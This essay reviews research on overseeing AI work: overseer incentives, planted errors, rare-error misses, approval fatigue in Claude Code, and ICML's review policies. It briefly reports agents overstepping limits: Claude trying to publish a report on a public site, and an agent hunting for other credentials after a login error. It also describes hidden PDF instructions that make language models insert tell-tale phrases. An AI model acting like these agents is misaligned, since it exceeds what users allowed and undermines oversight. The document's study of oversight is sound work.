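This also grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, because effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong. If *x* is the accuracy of the submitted answers, more effort raises *x* by an amount proportional to *p*. To make the effort worthwhile, pay must therefore rise with *x* at a rate of at least *C*/(1 − *x*). Integrating this rate as *x* approaches 1 gives the logarithm.

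The second theorem applies to many common forms of quality control. Gold questions, which are items with known answers that a principal mixes in with ordinary work, normally expose people who guess. But an overseer who copies the AI passes them whenever the AI is right, so they work no better than paying for accuracy on a few items. Spot checks and agreement checks have the same weakness, the latter because copying an accurate AI is an easy way to agree with a careful colleague.

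The logarithmic bound is much weaker than the first one. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold while log(1/*p*) only triples. The theorem also applies only if payments are never negative. If a principal could fine overseers 800 euros for each missed error, overseers would exert an effort of 0.8 at an error rate of 0.1%, and a fee of 0.48 euros per output would cover both the effort and the average fine. But few people would accept the risk of such a large fine for so small a fee.

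The proof is also limited because it requires one fixed rule to sustain effort at every error rate. A principal who knows *p* can pay much less by combining many outputs into one bonus. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% and the principal pays 977 euros if all of an overseer's 1,000 answers are correct, and nothing otherwise. In the simple model, the overseer's best choice is again an effort of 0.8, and the average cost is 0.80 euros per output, compared with 800 under the fixed reward.

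This rule has serious drawbacks in practice. The principal has to find out whether all 1,000 answers were correct, which takes scarce expert time. Luck also matters, since a careful overseer loses the bonus 18% of the time and one who reads nothing wins it 37% of the time. The cost rises again if the AI improves further. At an error rate of 0.01%, a bonus for 1,000 correct answers costs 8 euros per output, and the principal would need to combine 10,000 answers to bring it back to 0.80. The collapse is therefore slightly less inevitable than the theorem suggests, but avoiding it this way takes a great many outputs and trusted checks.

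### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, in which the principal deliberately shows the overseer an AI answer that the principal knows is wrong. Each output becomes a sentinel task with probability *ρ*. The overseer doesn't know which outputs these are, and earns a bonus *b* for each one they correct. Unlike with an ordinary gold question, the overseer can't pass a sentinel task by copying the AI.

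In the simple model, the overseer now expects to gain *ρbe* − *e*²/2 and chooses *e* = *ρb*, which does not depend on the AI's error rate. If one output in twenty is a sentinel task and the bonus is 16 euros, effort is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The average bonus is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 euros per output, which equals the part of the pay in the table that rewarded care. The principal no longer pays for the AI's own correct answers. This is only slightly cheaper than the 1,000-answer bonus, but the sums at stake are small and nobody has to recheck ordinary outputs.

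The principal can create sentinel tasks by altering correct AI answers, for example by shifting the box an AI has drawn around an object in a picture. This is easy to do in large numbers, but the errors may look artificial. The principal can instead reuse real mistakes that earlier overseers corrected. These look natural, but a reliable AI produces few of them. A principal who doesn't control the AI can also add tasks the AI is known to get wrong, although this changes the mix of work.

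Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations using existing data. In one, simulated annotators labelled whether people in a 2020 survey approved of the presidential candidates' post-election messages, and the aim was to estimate the approval rate to a given precision. The new method, which also chose which items to label, cost about 80% less than three standard methods. In another simulation, about protein properties, it cost about 70% less.

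The annotators were simulated and followed the same formula that the scheme's design assumes. Under the standard methods, the principal paid them enough to induce an effort of 0.8. The savings therefore partly reflect the theory, though they seem robust to some errors in the formula. When the annotators put in only 25% to 75% of the effort that the formula predicted, the scheme still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives for the same money.

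### How overseers could get round it

An overseer who can always recognise planted errors will work only on those. Otherwise, effort on an output depends on how likely the overseer thinks it is to be planted. If ordinary outputs look slightly more natural than planted ones, and the overseer puts this chance at 4% instead of 5%, effort on them falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Yin and colleagues argue that real past mistakes are hard to recognise without checking the answer, which is the work the principal wants done. This seems right for fresh examples, but overseers may remember a mistake they have seen before or warn one another about it.

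An overseer who uses an AI tool is probably a bigger threat. Suppose the tool catches 90% of the planted errors. The overseer can then earn 0.05 × 16 × 0.9 = 0.72 euros per output without reading anything. Reading helps only with the remaining tenth, so the best effort falls to 0.08. The incentive has collapsed again, with the tool's miss rate in place of *p*. The principal could plant only errors that current tools miss, but these get harder to find as the tools improve, and it takes an expert to confirm that they are errors.

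The model also assumes that overseers never reject a correct answer or replace it with a wrong one. This is fairly harmless in labelling, where overseers have to supply the right label to earn the bonus. But many overseers, such as those who vet a coding agent's commands, only approve or reject. They could reject everything, catch every planted error and earn 0.80 euros per output for no effort. The principal can require overseers to point out what is wrong, and also plant outputs known to be correct and deduct pay for rejecting them. Both measures make the scheme more expensive to run.

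Finally, planted errors use up evaluators' time. At a rate of 5%, a team that can read 1,000 outputs reads about 950 real ones. Somebody also has to prepare the errors and make sure none ends up in the finished program. Planting fewer errors would save time, but research on how people search for rare things suggests that planting only one in 200 outputs would lose much of the benefit. The formula does not include this effect. Since only the product *ρb* matters in it, it predicts that planting errors at that rate with a bonus of 160 euros would give the same effort for the same average bonus.

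### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied rare targets for decades, mostly with radiology and airport security in mind. In a typical experiment, people look for a letter T among many similar Ls and report whether it is there. They miss a larger share of the Ts when Ts are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, while reported miss rates reach 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may not be the only cause of the professionals' misses, because real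 tumours and weapons can also be hard to see.

The prevalence effect may occur because people become worse at telling targets from other things, or because they demand more evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. They found a very large shift towards answering "absent" when targets were rare, and no reliable change in the ability to tell targets from other things. The average shift is probably somewhat exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The pattern did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

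The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had answered correctly. Caruso and colleagues suggest that being told repeatedly that "absent" was right strengthens the habit of saying it. Overseers of a reliable AI might similarly develop a habit of approving its outputs if they quickly learn after each approval that the output worked.

These findings make the incentive problem worse. The model of Yin and colleagues assumes that a given effort catches the same share of errors however rare they are. If people miss a larger share as errors become rarer, *q*(*e*) falls along with *p*, and the principal has to pay for more effort to get the same protection. Paying more may also be a weak remedy. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, but a target's frequency influenced them more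 than its reward. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. An overseer who wants the bonus may therefore still lose focus after an hour of correct outputs.

Skill may fade as well. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models overseers who learn from handling the AI's failures and forget when they let the AI do the work. To keep their skill constant, they must work on at least a share

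*γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

of cases themselves, where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is the speed of learning and *γ* the speed of forgetting. If learning and forgetting are equally fast, this share is 91% when the AI fails on a tenth of cases and 99% when it fails on a hundredth. An organisation that followed this rule would save hardly any work by using the AI. The exact numbers depend on rates that are hard to measure, and the requirement is lower if people also learn something from checking correct outputs. Planted errors might help here too, by giving overseers failures to practise on.

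### What planted targets do for detection

Planted targets can make people better at finding real ones even without a bonus. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that appeared in 10% of ordinary images. The students worked for course credit and earned nothing extra for finding a target. In the first experiment, they saw 50 added images with a target among 250 ordinary ones, and were told after each added image where the target was. The students then found more of the targets in the ordinary images, with hardly any extra false alarms.

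The benefit depended on what the planted targets looked like. In the second experiment, students searched for Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% the other. The share of ordinary targets that students found rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the common letter, but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for the rare one, an increase that could have been due to chance. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the difference.

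Planting only simple arithmetic errors might therefore make overseers better at finding arithmetic errors but no better at finding security holes. Sentinel tasks made from past mistakes have the same weakness whenever a new model fails in new ways. However, Becker and colleagues used letters with almost nothing in common, and they think varied examples of a broader category, such as weapons, might help people find other members of it. Nobody seems to know whether "bugs" are such a category.

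Becker and colleagues also found that planted targets helped even when students got no feedback, apparently by making targets seem more common. This is a problem for planting one error in 200 outputs and paying a larger bonus, because the incentive stays the same but overseers will hardly notice that errors have become more frequent. Feedback on planted targets gave a further, smaller benefit. Together with the results of Caruso and colleagues, this suggests telling overseers promptly about planted errors they missed, but sending few messages that confirm routine approvals.

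The time spent on planted targets could instead go to a second reader. Chen and Howe compared the two uses in a laboratory imitation of breast screening, keeping the total workload the same. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved went to planted targets, which raised the proportion of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planting led people to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, with no clear improvement in telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial. Their experiments were small, with seven pairs of first readers in each, but the results are a reason to count false alarms as well as caught errors.

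### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports have used something like sentinel tasks for years. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. According to Becker and colleagues, the method is used mainly for training and monitoring. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, which is closer to a penalty than to the bonus Yin and colleagues propose.

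Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it. Screeners also said the system made the job more engaging. This evidence is encouraging because it comes from people doing real work over long periods. But airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways, such as better training or newer machines. The US government classifies the system's performance data, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it helps, or how well it works for threats that aren't in the picture library.

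Airports can also use the same picture library for a long time, because guns look much the same from one year to the next. Most overseers of AI lack this advantage, because a developer may replace its model every few months, and each new model may make different mistakes.

### Paying people not to accept the AI's answer

Another approach is to reward people for solving a problem themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that accepting an AI's answer takes no effort. If the effort of solving a problem is equivalent to losing an amount *λ*, and being right instead of wrong is worth *V*, a rational person accepts the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than *λ*/*V*. For example, if a correct answer earns 6 pence and the effort is equivalent to losing 2 pence, people should accept the AI's answer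 unless they are more than 33 percentage points more likely to be right.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, then either accepted the suggestion or went to another screen to choose an answer themselves. One group of 60 earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen it themselves. One of these groups could earn a 3 pence bonus on every picture, and the other could earn a 6 pence bonus only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low.

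| | No bonus | Same bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggestions accepted directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose "solve" but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance of the AI's suggestions, but accuracy barely changed. Some participants clicked "solve" and entered the AI's answer anyway, and several said they did this for the money. Some of these matches must have come from people who honestly agreed with the AI, as the 17.3% in the group without a bonus suggests. A principal who measured only how often people directly accepted the AI's answer would have judged the bonus on every picture to be the best scheme, though it gave the worst accuracy.

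The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on the pictures it was meant for, those that people usually classify better than the AI. It also made the work slower and more mentally taxing. The experiment provides little evidence about very reliable AI, however, because Holstein and colleagues chose the pictures so that people had the advantage on a third of them. Participants therefore saw AI errors frequently, while the contracting paradox concerns overseers who may wait days for one.

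The targeted bonus relied on the AI's confidence to show where it was likely to be wrong. Drawing on Bastani and Cachon's work, Wharton similarly advises organisations to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know when to check. Suppose, in the simple model, that an AI errs on 1% of outputs and that overseers can identify in advance a tenth of the outputs that contains all the errors. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a reward of 8 euros per correct answer is enough there, and the average cost per output falls from 80 euros to about 0.78. But nobody is then paid to check the other nine tenths, so if the AI is ever confidently wrong there, the error will go through.

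## Where do people overseeing AI cut corners?

An overseer who approves an output without reading it may be tired, may have decided that reading isn't worth the trouble, may have a quota that leaves no time for it, or may not know what to look for. Bonuses and penalties can change a decision about whether reading is worthwhile, but they do much less for someone who is exhausted, has a few seconds per case, or couldn't recognise the error anyway. Most studies record only the verdict, so one has to infer the reason from the circumstances.

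### Approving commands by habit

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

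A 97% approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. Most commands are safe, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. To measure care, Anthropic needed commands that it knew to be dangerous. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, since only the text of the request had changed.)

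Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, an AI model that checks an agent's actions and blocks those it considers risky. It blocked 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
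|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

Anthropic published the test to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default for most subscribers. The design probably made people look worse than they are, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and could have guessed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could do real damage. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The classifier's score also means little without its false alarm rate. The earlier post reports that the version at that time blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees,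 and that it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could two other things. People who click without reading get through more requests, so careless testers may have been overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late. After fifty harmless requests, people also come to expect another harmless one, much as people in visual search experiments learn to answer "absent" when targets are rare. A break would relieve tiredness but might not change that expectation.

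Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions where people worked on their own projects. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged by Anthropic's safety monitoring, and came from accounts that had agreed to such use. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the figures don't cover sessions that the monitoring did not flag.

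The earlier post concedes that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice can be sound despite the test, which measured people who got dozens of requests, nearly all of them routine. Someone who gets one request a day, marked as risky, may well read it.

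### Approving in bulk

Users can also avoid permission requests by approving whole classes of commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, so the agent could do nearly anything. About 62% of users had turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

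Engineers who turn off the checks at least do so openly, so their organisation can find out that nobody is checking. If they instead approve every request unread, the organisation has a record of thousands of human approvals and may believe that people reviewed the requests.

Professionals sign off in bulk too. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, rejected claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and passed mismatches to the doctors. Over two months in 2022, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, so Cigna would have needed many more doctors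 to get careful reviews, whatever bonuses it offered them.

Cigna disputed the account, saying that the software sped up routine payments and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients sued in California, where a federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and requires them to consider the patient's own clinical history.

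Such a law still doesn't show how much effort reviewers put in, though timing data can help identify the worst cases. A reviewer who averages 1.2 seconds per file can't be reading them, but a slower click doesn't prove that anyone read the file.

### Skimming papers

Peer review offers a cleaner test of whether people read what they judge. Slides from the 2025 NeurIPS session *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* describe one such test. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one deliberate major error in something the paper claimed as a key contribution. The errors were in the main text, so reviewers couldn't have missed them by skipping an appendix. A leading machine learning conference put the variants through its normal review process, which produced 79 reviews.

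Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, gives a breakdown from a talk by Shah. In 54 reviews there was no comment on the flawed part, 19 called it sound, and one said that it looked "really fishy". (These figures leave five reviews unexplained.)

The 19 reviewers who vouched for something false are more worrying than the 54 who said nothing, at least for anyone relying on reviews. Some of the 19 may have lacked the knowledge to see the problem. That is less likely for the most obvious of the three errors, because GPT-4, a weak model by current standards, found it every time. GPT-4 found a second error only after a hint about where to look, and never found the third. Shah warns against generalising from the test, which used variants of a single paper.

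Spotting an invented reference takes no expertise. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 accepted papers and confirmed 100 references that match no real work or badly misdescribe one. These appeared in just over fifty papers, each of which had passed at least three reviewers. One paper had at least thirteen. Some of the references listed authors called "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". Shmatko and colleagues work for GPTZero, which sells software for finding such references, but anyone can check the examples they published.

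NeurIPS had told its reviewers to flag invented references that year, according to a board statement reported by Fortune (2026). Some reviewers may have done so and got the papers rejected, in which case the accepted papers show only the cases where checking failed. Still, the instruction clearly wasn't enough, because checking takes a lot of time and reviewers get nothing for it. If a paper has 50 references, each takes a minute to look up, and about 1% of papers are affected, a reviewer would spend some 80 hours checking for each affected paper found. Few people would do this willingly, and software can do most of it.

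Shmatko and colleagues had earlier found 50 invented references in submissions to ICLR 2026. These are weaker evidence of skimming, because the papers were still under review. But ICLR's reviewers had very little time. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025) reports that they had an average of five papers to review in two weeks, which a senior organiser called much more than in the past. At three hours per paper, that is fifteen hours on top of a full-time job. Time pressure also leads to other shortcuts. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers who broke ICML's rules on AI use often did so because of their workload.

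### Leaving agent-written code unreviewed

Code review leaves a public record on GitHub, so researchers can study it on a large scale. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in fairly popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed another 23%, and people visibly took part in only 16%.

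Much of this apparent neglect of agent-written code comes from which projects use agents. When Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written changes within the same projects, the difference in human participation almost disappeared.

| Pull requests | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
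| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI agents | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some visible human part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

When people took part, 26% of their comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone who writes such an instruction may have studied the code closely or only seen a red warning. The remaining comments don't all reflect careful reading either, because Duma and colleagues counted a bare "looks good to me" as human review.

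The record has two large gaps. A maintainer who reads a change and approves it without comment looks the same as one who never read it. The figures also include pull requests that were never merged, and ignoring those does no harm to the program. A volunteer who never opens the twelfth automated proposal of the day is saving effort sensibly. The same figures would be much more alarming if they covered only merged changes.

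Some evidence suggests that projects don't automatically merge changes that an AI has reviewed. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, found that projects merged 45% of the changes that only AI agents had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. People may have chosen to review the more promising changes, so the difference doesn't show that their reviews improved the code.

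Other studies differ on how much attention people give to agents' work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones. The median pull request in both groups had no comments on specific lines of code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers did 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. Both findings can be true if people ignore many of the agents' changes and spend longer on the rest. More rounds could also mean the code had more faults, or the agent kept failing to fix them.

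### Looking for support instead of errors

Some overseers spend time checking and still approve wrong answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation bias* (2025, later presented at AAAI 2026) as a problem for scalable oversight, research on how people or weaker AI systems could supervise AI more capable than themselves. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports one's existing opinion.

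In their first experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's direct answer was right for three out of four, and told people that it was right most of the time. People's first guesses were slightly better than chance, and 71% of their final answers were right. They would have reached 75% by always accepting the AI's direct answer.

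Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Some participants also knew about a possible £6 bonus, but this had no clear effect. It was a poor test of incentives because the bonus depended on whether another AI could greatly improve its accuracy by imitating the participant's questions, and nobody earned it.

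The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, for $17.50 per question. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, again right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research while recording their screens. Half also got a list of AI-generated questions to look into. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who never saw an AI answer also averaged 73%.

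After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Research sometimes misleads people, but if they weigh what they find correctly, it should on average lower their confidence in a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants instead became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. If so, an answer with nine true statements and one fatal mistake would gain credibility from nine of the ten possible checks.

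Paying for correct answers didn't solve the problem. The last 39 participants could earn another $15 for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong answers, and they were about as accurate as earlier participants. The comparison is rough because Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions at the same time and did not assign the bonus at random. Still, these participants had time, a record of their work and a strong reason to be right, which is more than most overseers have.

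Hiding the AI's answer until the overseer has done some research might make the overseer's mistakes less likely to coincide with the AI's, though the group of ten suggests it won't necessarily make the overseer more accurate. A quick guess before seeing the answer is apparently not enough, since participants in both experiments had already made one.

### What a bonus can fix

Whether reading is worthwhile depends on who bears the loss. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and repairing the damage takes the user four hours. Reading a command then saves the user 14 seconds of repair work on average, so if careful reading takes 20 seconds, the user is better off approving commands without reading them. If colleagues also lose 36 hours to the damage, reading saves 144 seconds across the company, which should want the user to read. A bonus for catching planted errors can give the user a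 reason to do so, if the user has the time and skill to earn it.

A bonus doesn't give an overseer more time. Suppose an overseer has eight hours for 240 outputs, and checking one properly takes five minutes. They can properly check at most 96. With a large enough bonus, they may check 96 well and approve the other 144 unread, which could be better or worse than spending two minutes on each output. Checking every output properly would require fewer outputs or more overseers.

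A principal can find out which problem it has by changing one condition at a time and measuring how many planted errors people catch.

| Problem | Change that should improve detection | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | A break, with pay and workload unchanged | Shorter sessions, fewer routine requests |
| Reading isn't worth the effort | A bonus for errors caught | Planted errors with rewards |
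| Time quota | More minutes per output, with the same pay | Fewer outputs per person |
| Lack of skill | An expert in the same conditions | Better matching or training |
| Confirmation bias | Research before seeing the AI's answer | Independent verdicts, arguments for both sides |

None of the studies above did this systematically. Anthropic's test varied only how many requests people had already seen, and the inserted-flaw test had no group that got more time or a reward. Adding such groups to a test with a thousand paid testers would be cheap.

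### Commands or plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a command, so evidently they don't approve everything out of habit.

A user usually knows what a plan should achieve and can judge it without understanding every technical step. Reading the plan also benefits the user quickly. If reading takes two minutes and 39% of plans would each waste twenty minutes of work, reading saves almost eight minutes of work per plan on average. Rejecting a command rarely benefits the user as much.

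Grouping actions so that the overseer makes one decision about the whole set also makes each decision more likely to include an error. If each command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, a set of 50 has about a 1 in 20 chance of containing a dangerous one. This should help with both the weak incentives and the lapses of attention that rare errors cause. But the commands have to share a purpose that a person can judge. If fifty unrelated insurance claims were grouped into one decision, the overseer would still have to open all fifty files to assess them.

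Many rejections may only mean that the user wanted a different feature, so the two rejection rates don't show that people are thirteen times better at catching danger in plans. A fair comparison with the 13.6% would require planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users notice it, which nobody has reported doing.

Plans also omit whatever the agent improvises later. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another case, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. Even a careful reading of the original plan would not have revealed either action. A person or program still has to compare the agent's actions with what the user approved.

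Approved plans could make that comparison easier. Anthropic found that when its classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. A plan that names the risky steps would record what the user agreed to, and the agent would need to interrupt only before doing anything the plan didn't cover. People would then see fewer requests, and each would be more likely to deserve attention.

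## When do evaluators hand the judgement to an AI tool, and can rules prevent it?

An evaluator who has no time to read an output can approve it unread, or paste it into a language model and submit the model's answer. In the second case, the evaluator delegates to an AI tool the judgement that the principal asked them to make. Delegation is harder to spot than blind approval because the verdict comes with reasons and specific comments. It also defeats much of the purpose of having a person check an AI's work, since the check then comes from another AI, or even the same one.

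A reviewer can get help from an AI model without delegating the judgement, for example by asking it to explain an unfamiliar theorem and then deciding alone whether the paper is good. But asking what a proof means easily leads to asking whether it is right. ICML 2026 tried to separate help from delegation in its rules and ran an experiment on them, which provides unusually good evidence on whether such rules work.

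### Two policies at one conference

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025, and its organisers surveyed past reviewers before the 2026 conference. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use the tools. Roughly 40% also said that losing AI help with their writing would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing. The two surveys were small, with 74 and 150 replies.

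ICML therefore adopted two policies. The conservative policy barred reviewers from using language models at any stage, except inadvertently through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let them use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish text they had written, but not to assess the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions, or outline or draft the review.

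Authors could require the conservative policy for their own paper, and did so for 29% of papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one, and half accepted either. ICML applied the ban only to reviewers who preferred the conservative policy or accepted either, so those who broke it had agreed to it beforehand. That agreement makes the violations harder to excuse, but it also makes this an easier test of a ban than most principals would face.

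### What permission changed

Kim and colleagues randomised the policies twice. The first experiment covered the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy. The researchers randomly moved 1,686 of these to the conservative policy, so all their reviewers worked under the ban. The other 15,191 papers could have reviewers from either group.

The second experiment randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. All of them had agreed to review under either policy, and all their assigned papers allowed the permissive one. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

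| | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Same paper: permissive review minus banned review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

Decisions, scores and confidence were almost identical under the two policies. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy in the first experiment and 5.5% longer in the second. Area chairs rated reviews written under the permissive policy slightly higher in the first experiment, but adjusting for length halved the difference, and there was no difference in the second. Goldberg and colleagues had shown that padding alone raises such ratings, so these reviews may not have been more useful.

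About 76% of surveyed reviewers who had used a language model said it had improved their reviews, and the same share said it had saved them time. The experiments offer little support for the belief that it improved reviews, and they did not measure time saved.

### Three measures of cheating

The ban's effect depends on how many people obeyed it, and three measures give very different answers.

| Measure | Result under the ban | What it picks up | What it misses |
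|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks in the PDFs | 1.5% of reviews | Text that a model wrote after reading the marked file | Most other uses |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers | Any use that people admit | Use that people forget or conceal, and reviewers already caught |
| Pangram, a text detector | 48% of reviews | Wording that looks wholly or partly AI-written | Use that leaves no trace in the wording |

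The hidden marks were instructions in the paper's file, normally invisible to a human reader, for any language model processing the file to include two specific phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer would almost never use both by accident. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

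A flag is therefore very strong evidence that a reviewer used AI, but its absence shows little, because the marks mainly catch reviewers who give a model the file and submit its text more or less unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the marks are not difficult to evade, and the marks were public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period.

Kim and colleagues ran the survey in July 2026, after the conference had made its decisions. Of 732 respondents who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. Only about 7% of reviewers took part. Holders of ICML's top reviewing award made up 41% of the reviewers who answered the question about awards, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Correcting for this overrepresentation raises the share who admitted use from 22.5% to 23.3%, but respondents may have been unusually conscientious in ways that awards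 don't capture.

For the third measure, Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified 47.8% of the reviews of papers under the ban as AI-generated or mixed, give or take six percentage points. Even for reviews by people who had actively chosen the ban, the share was 41%.

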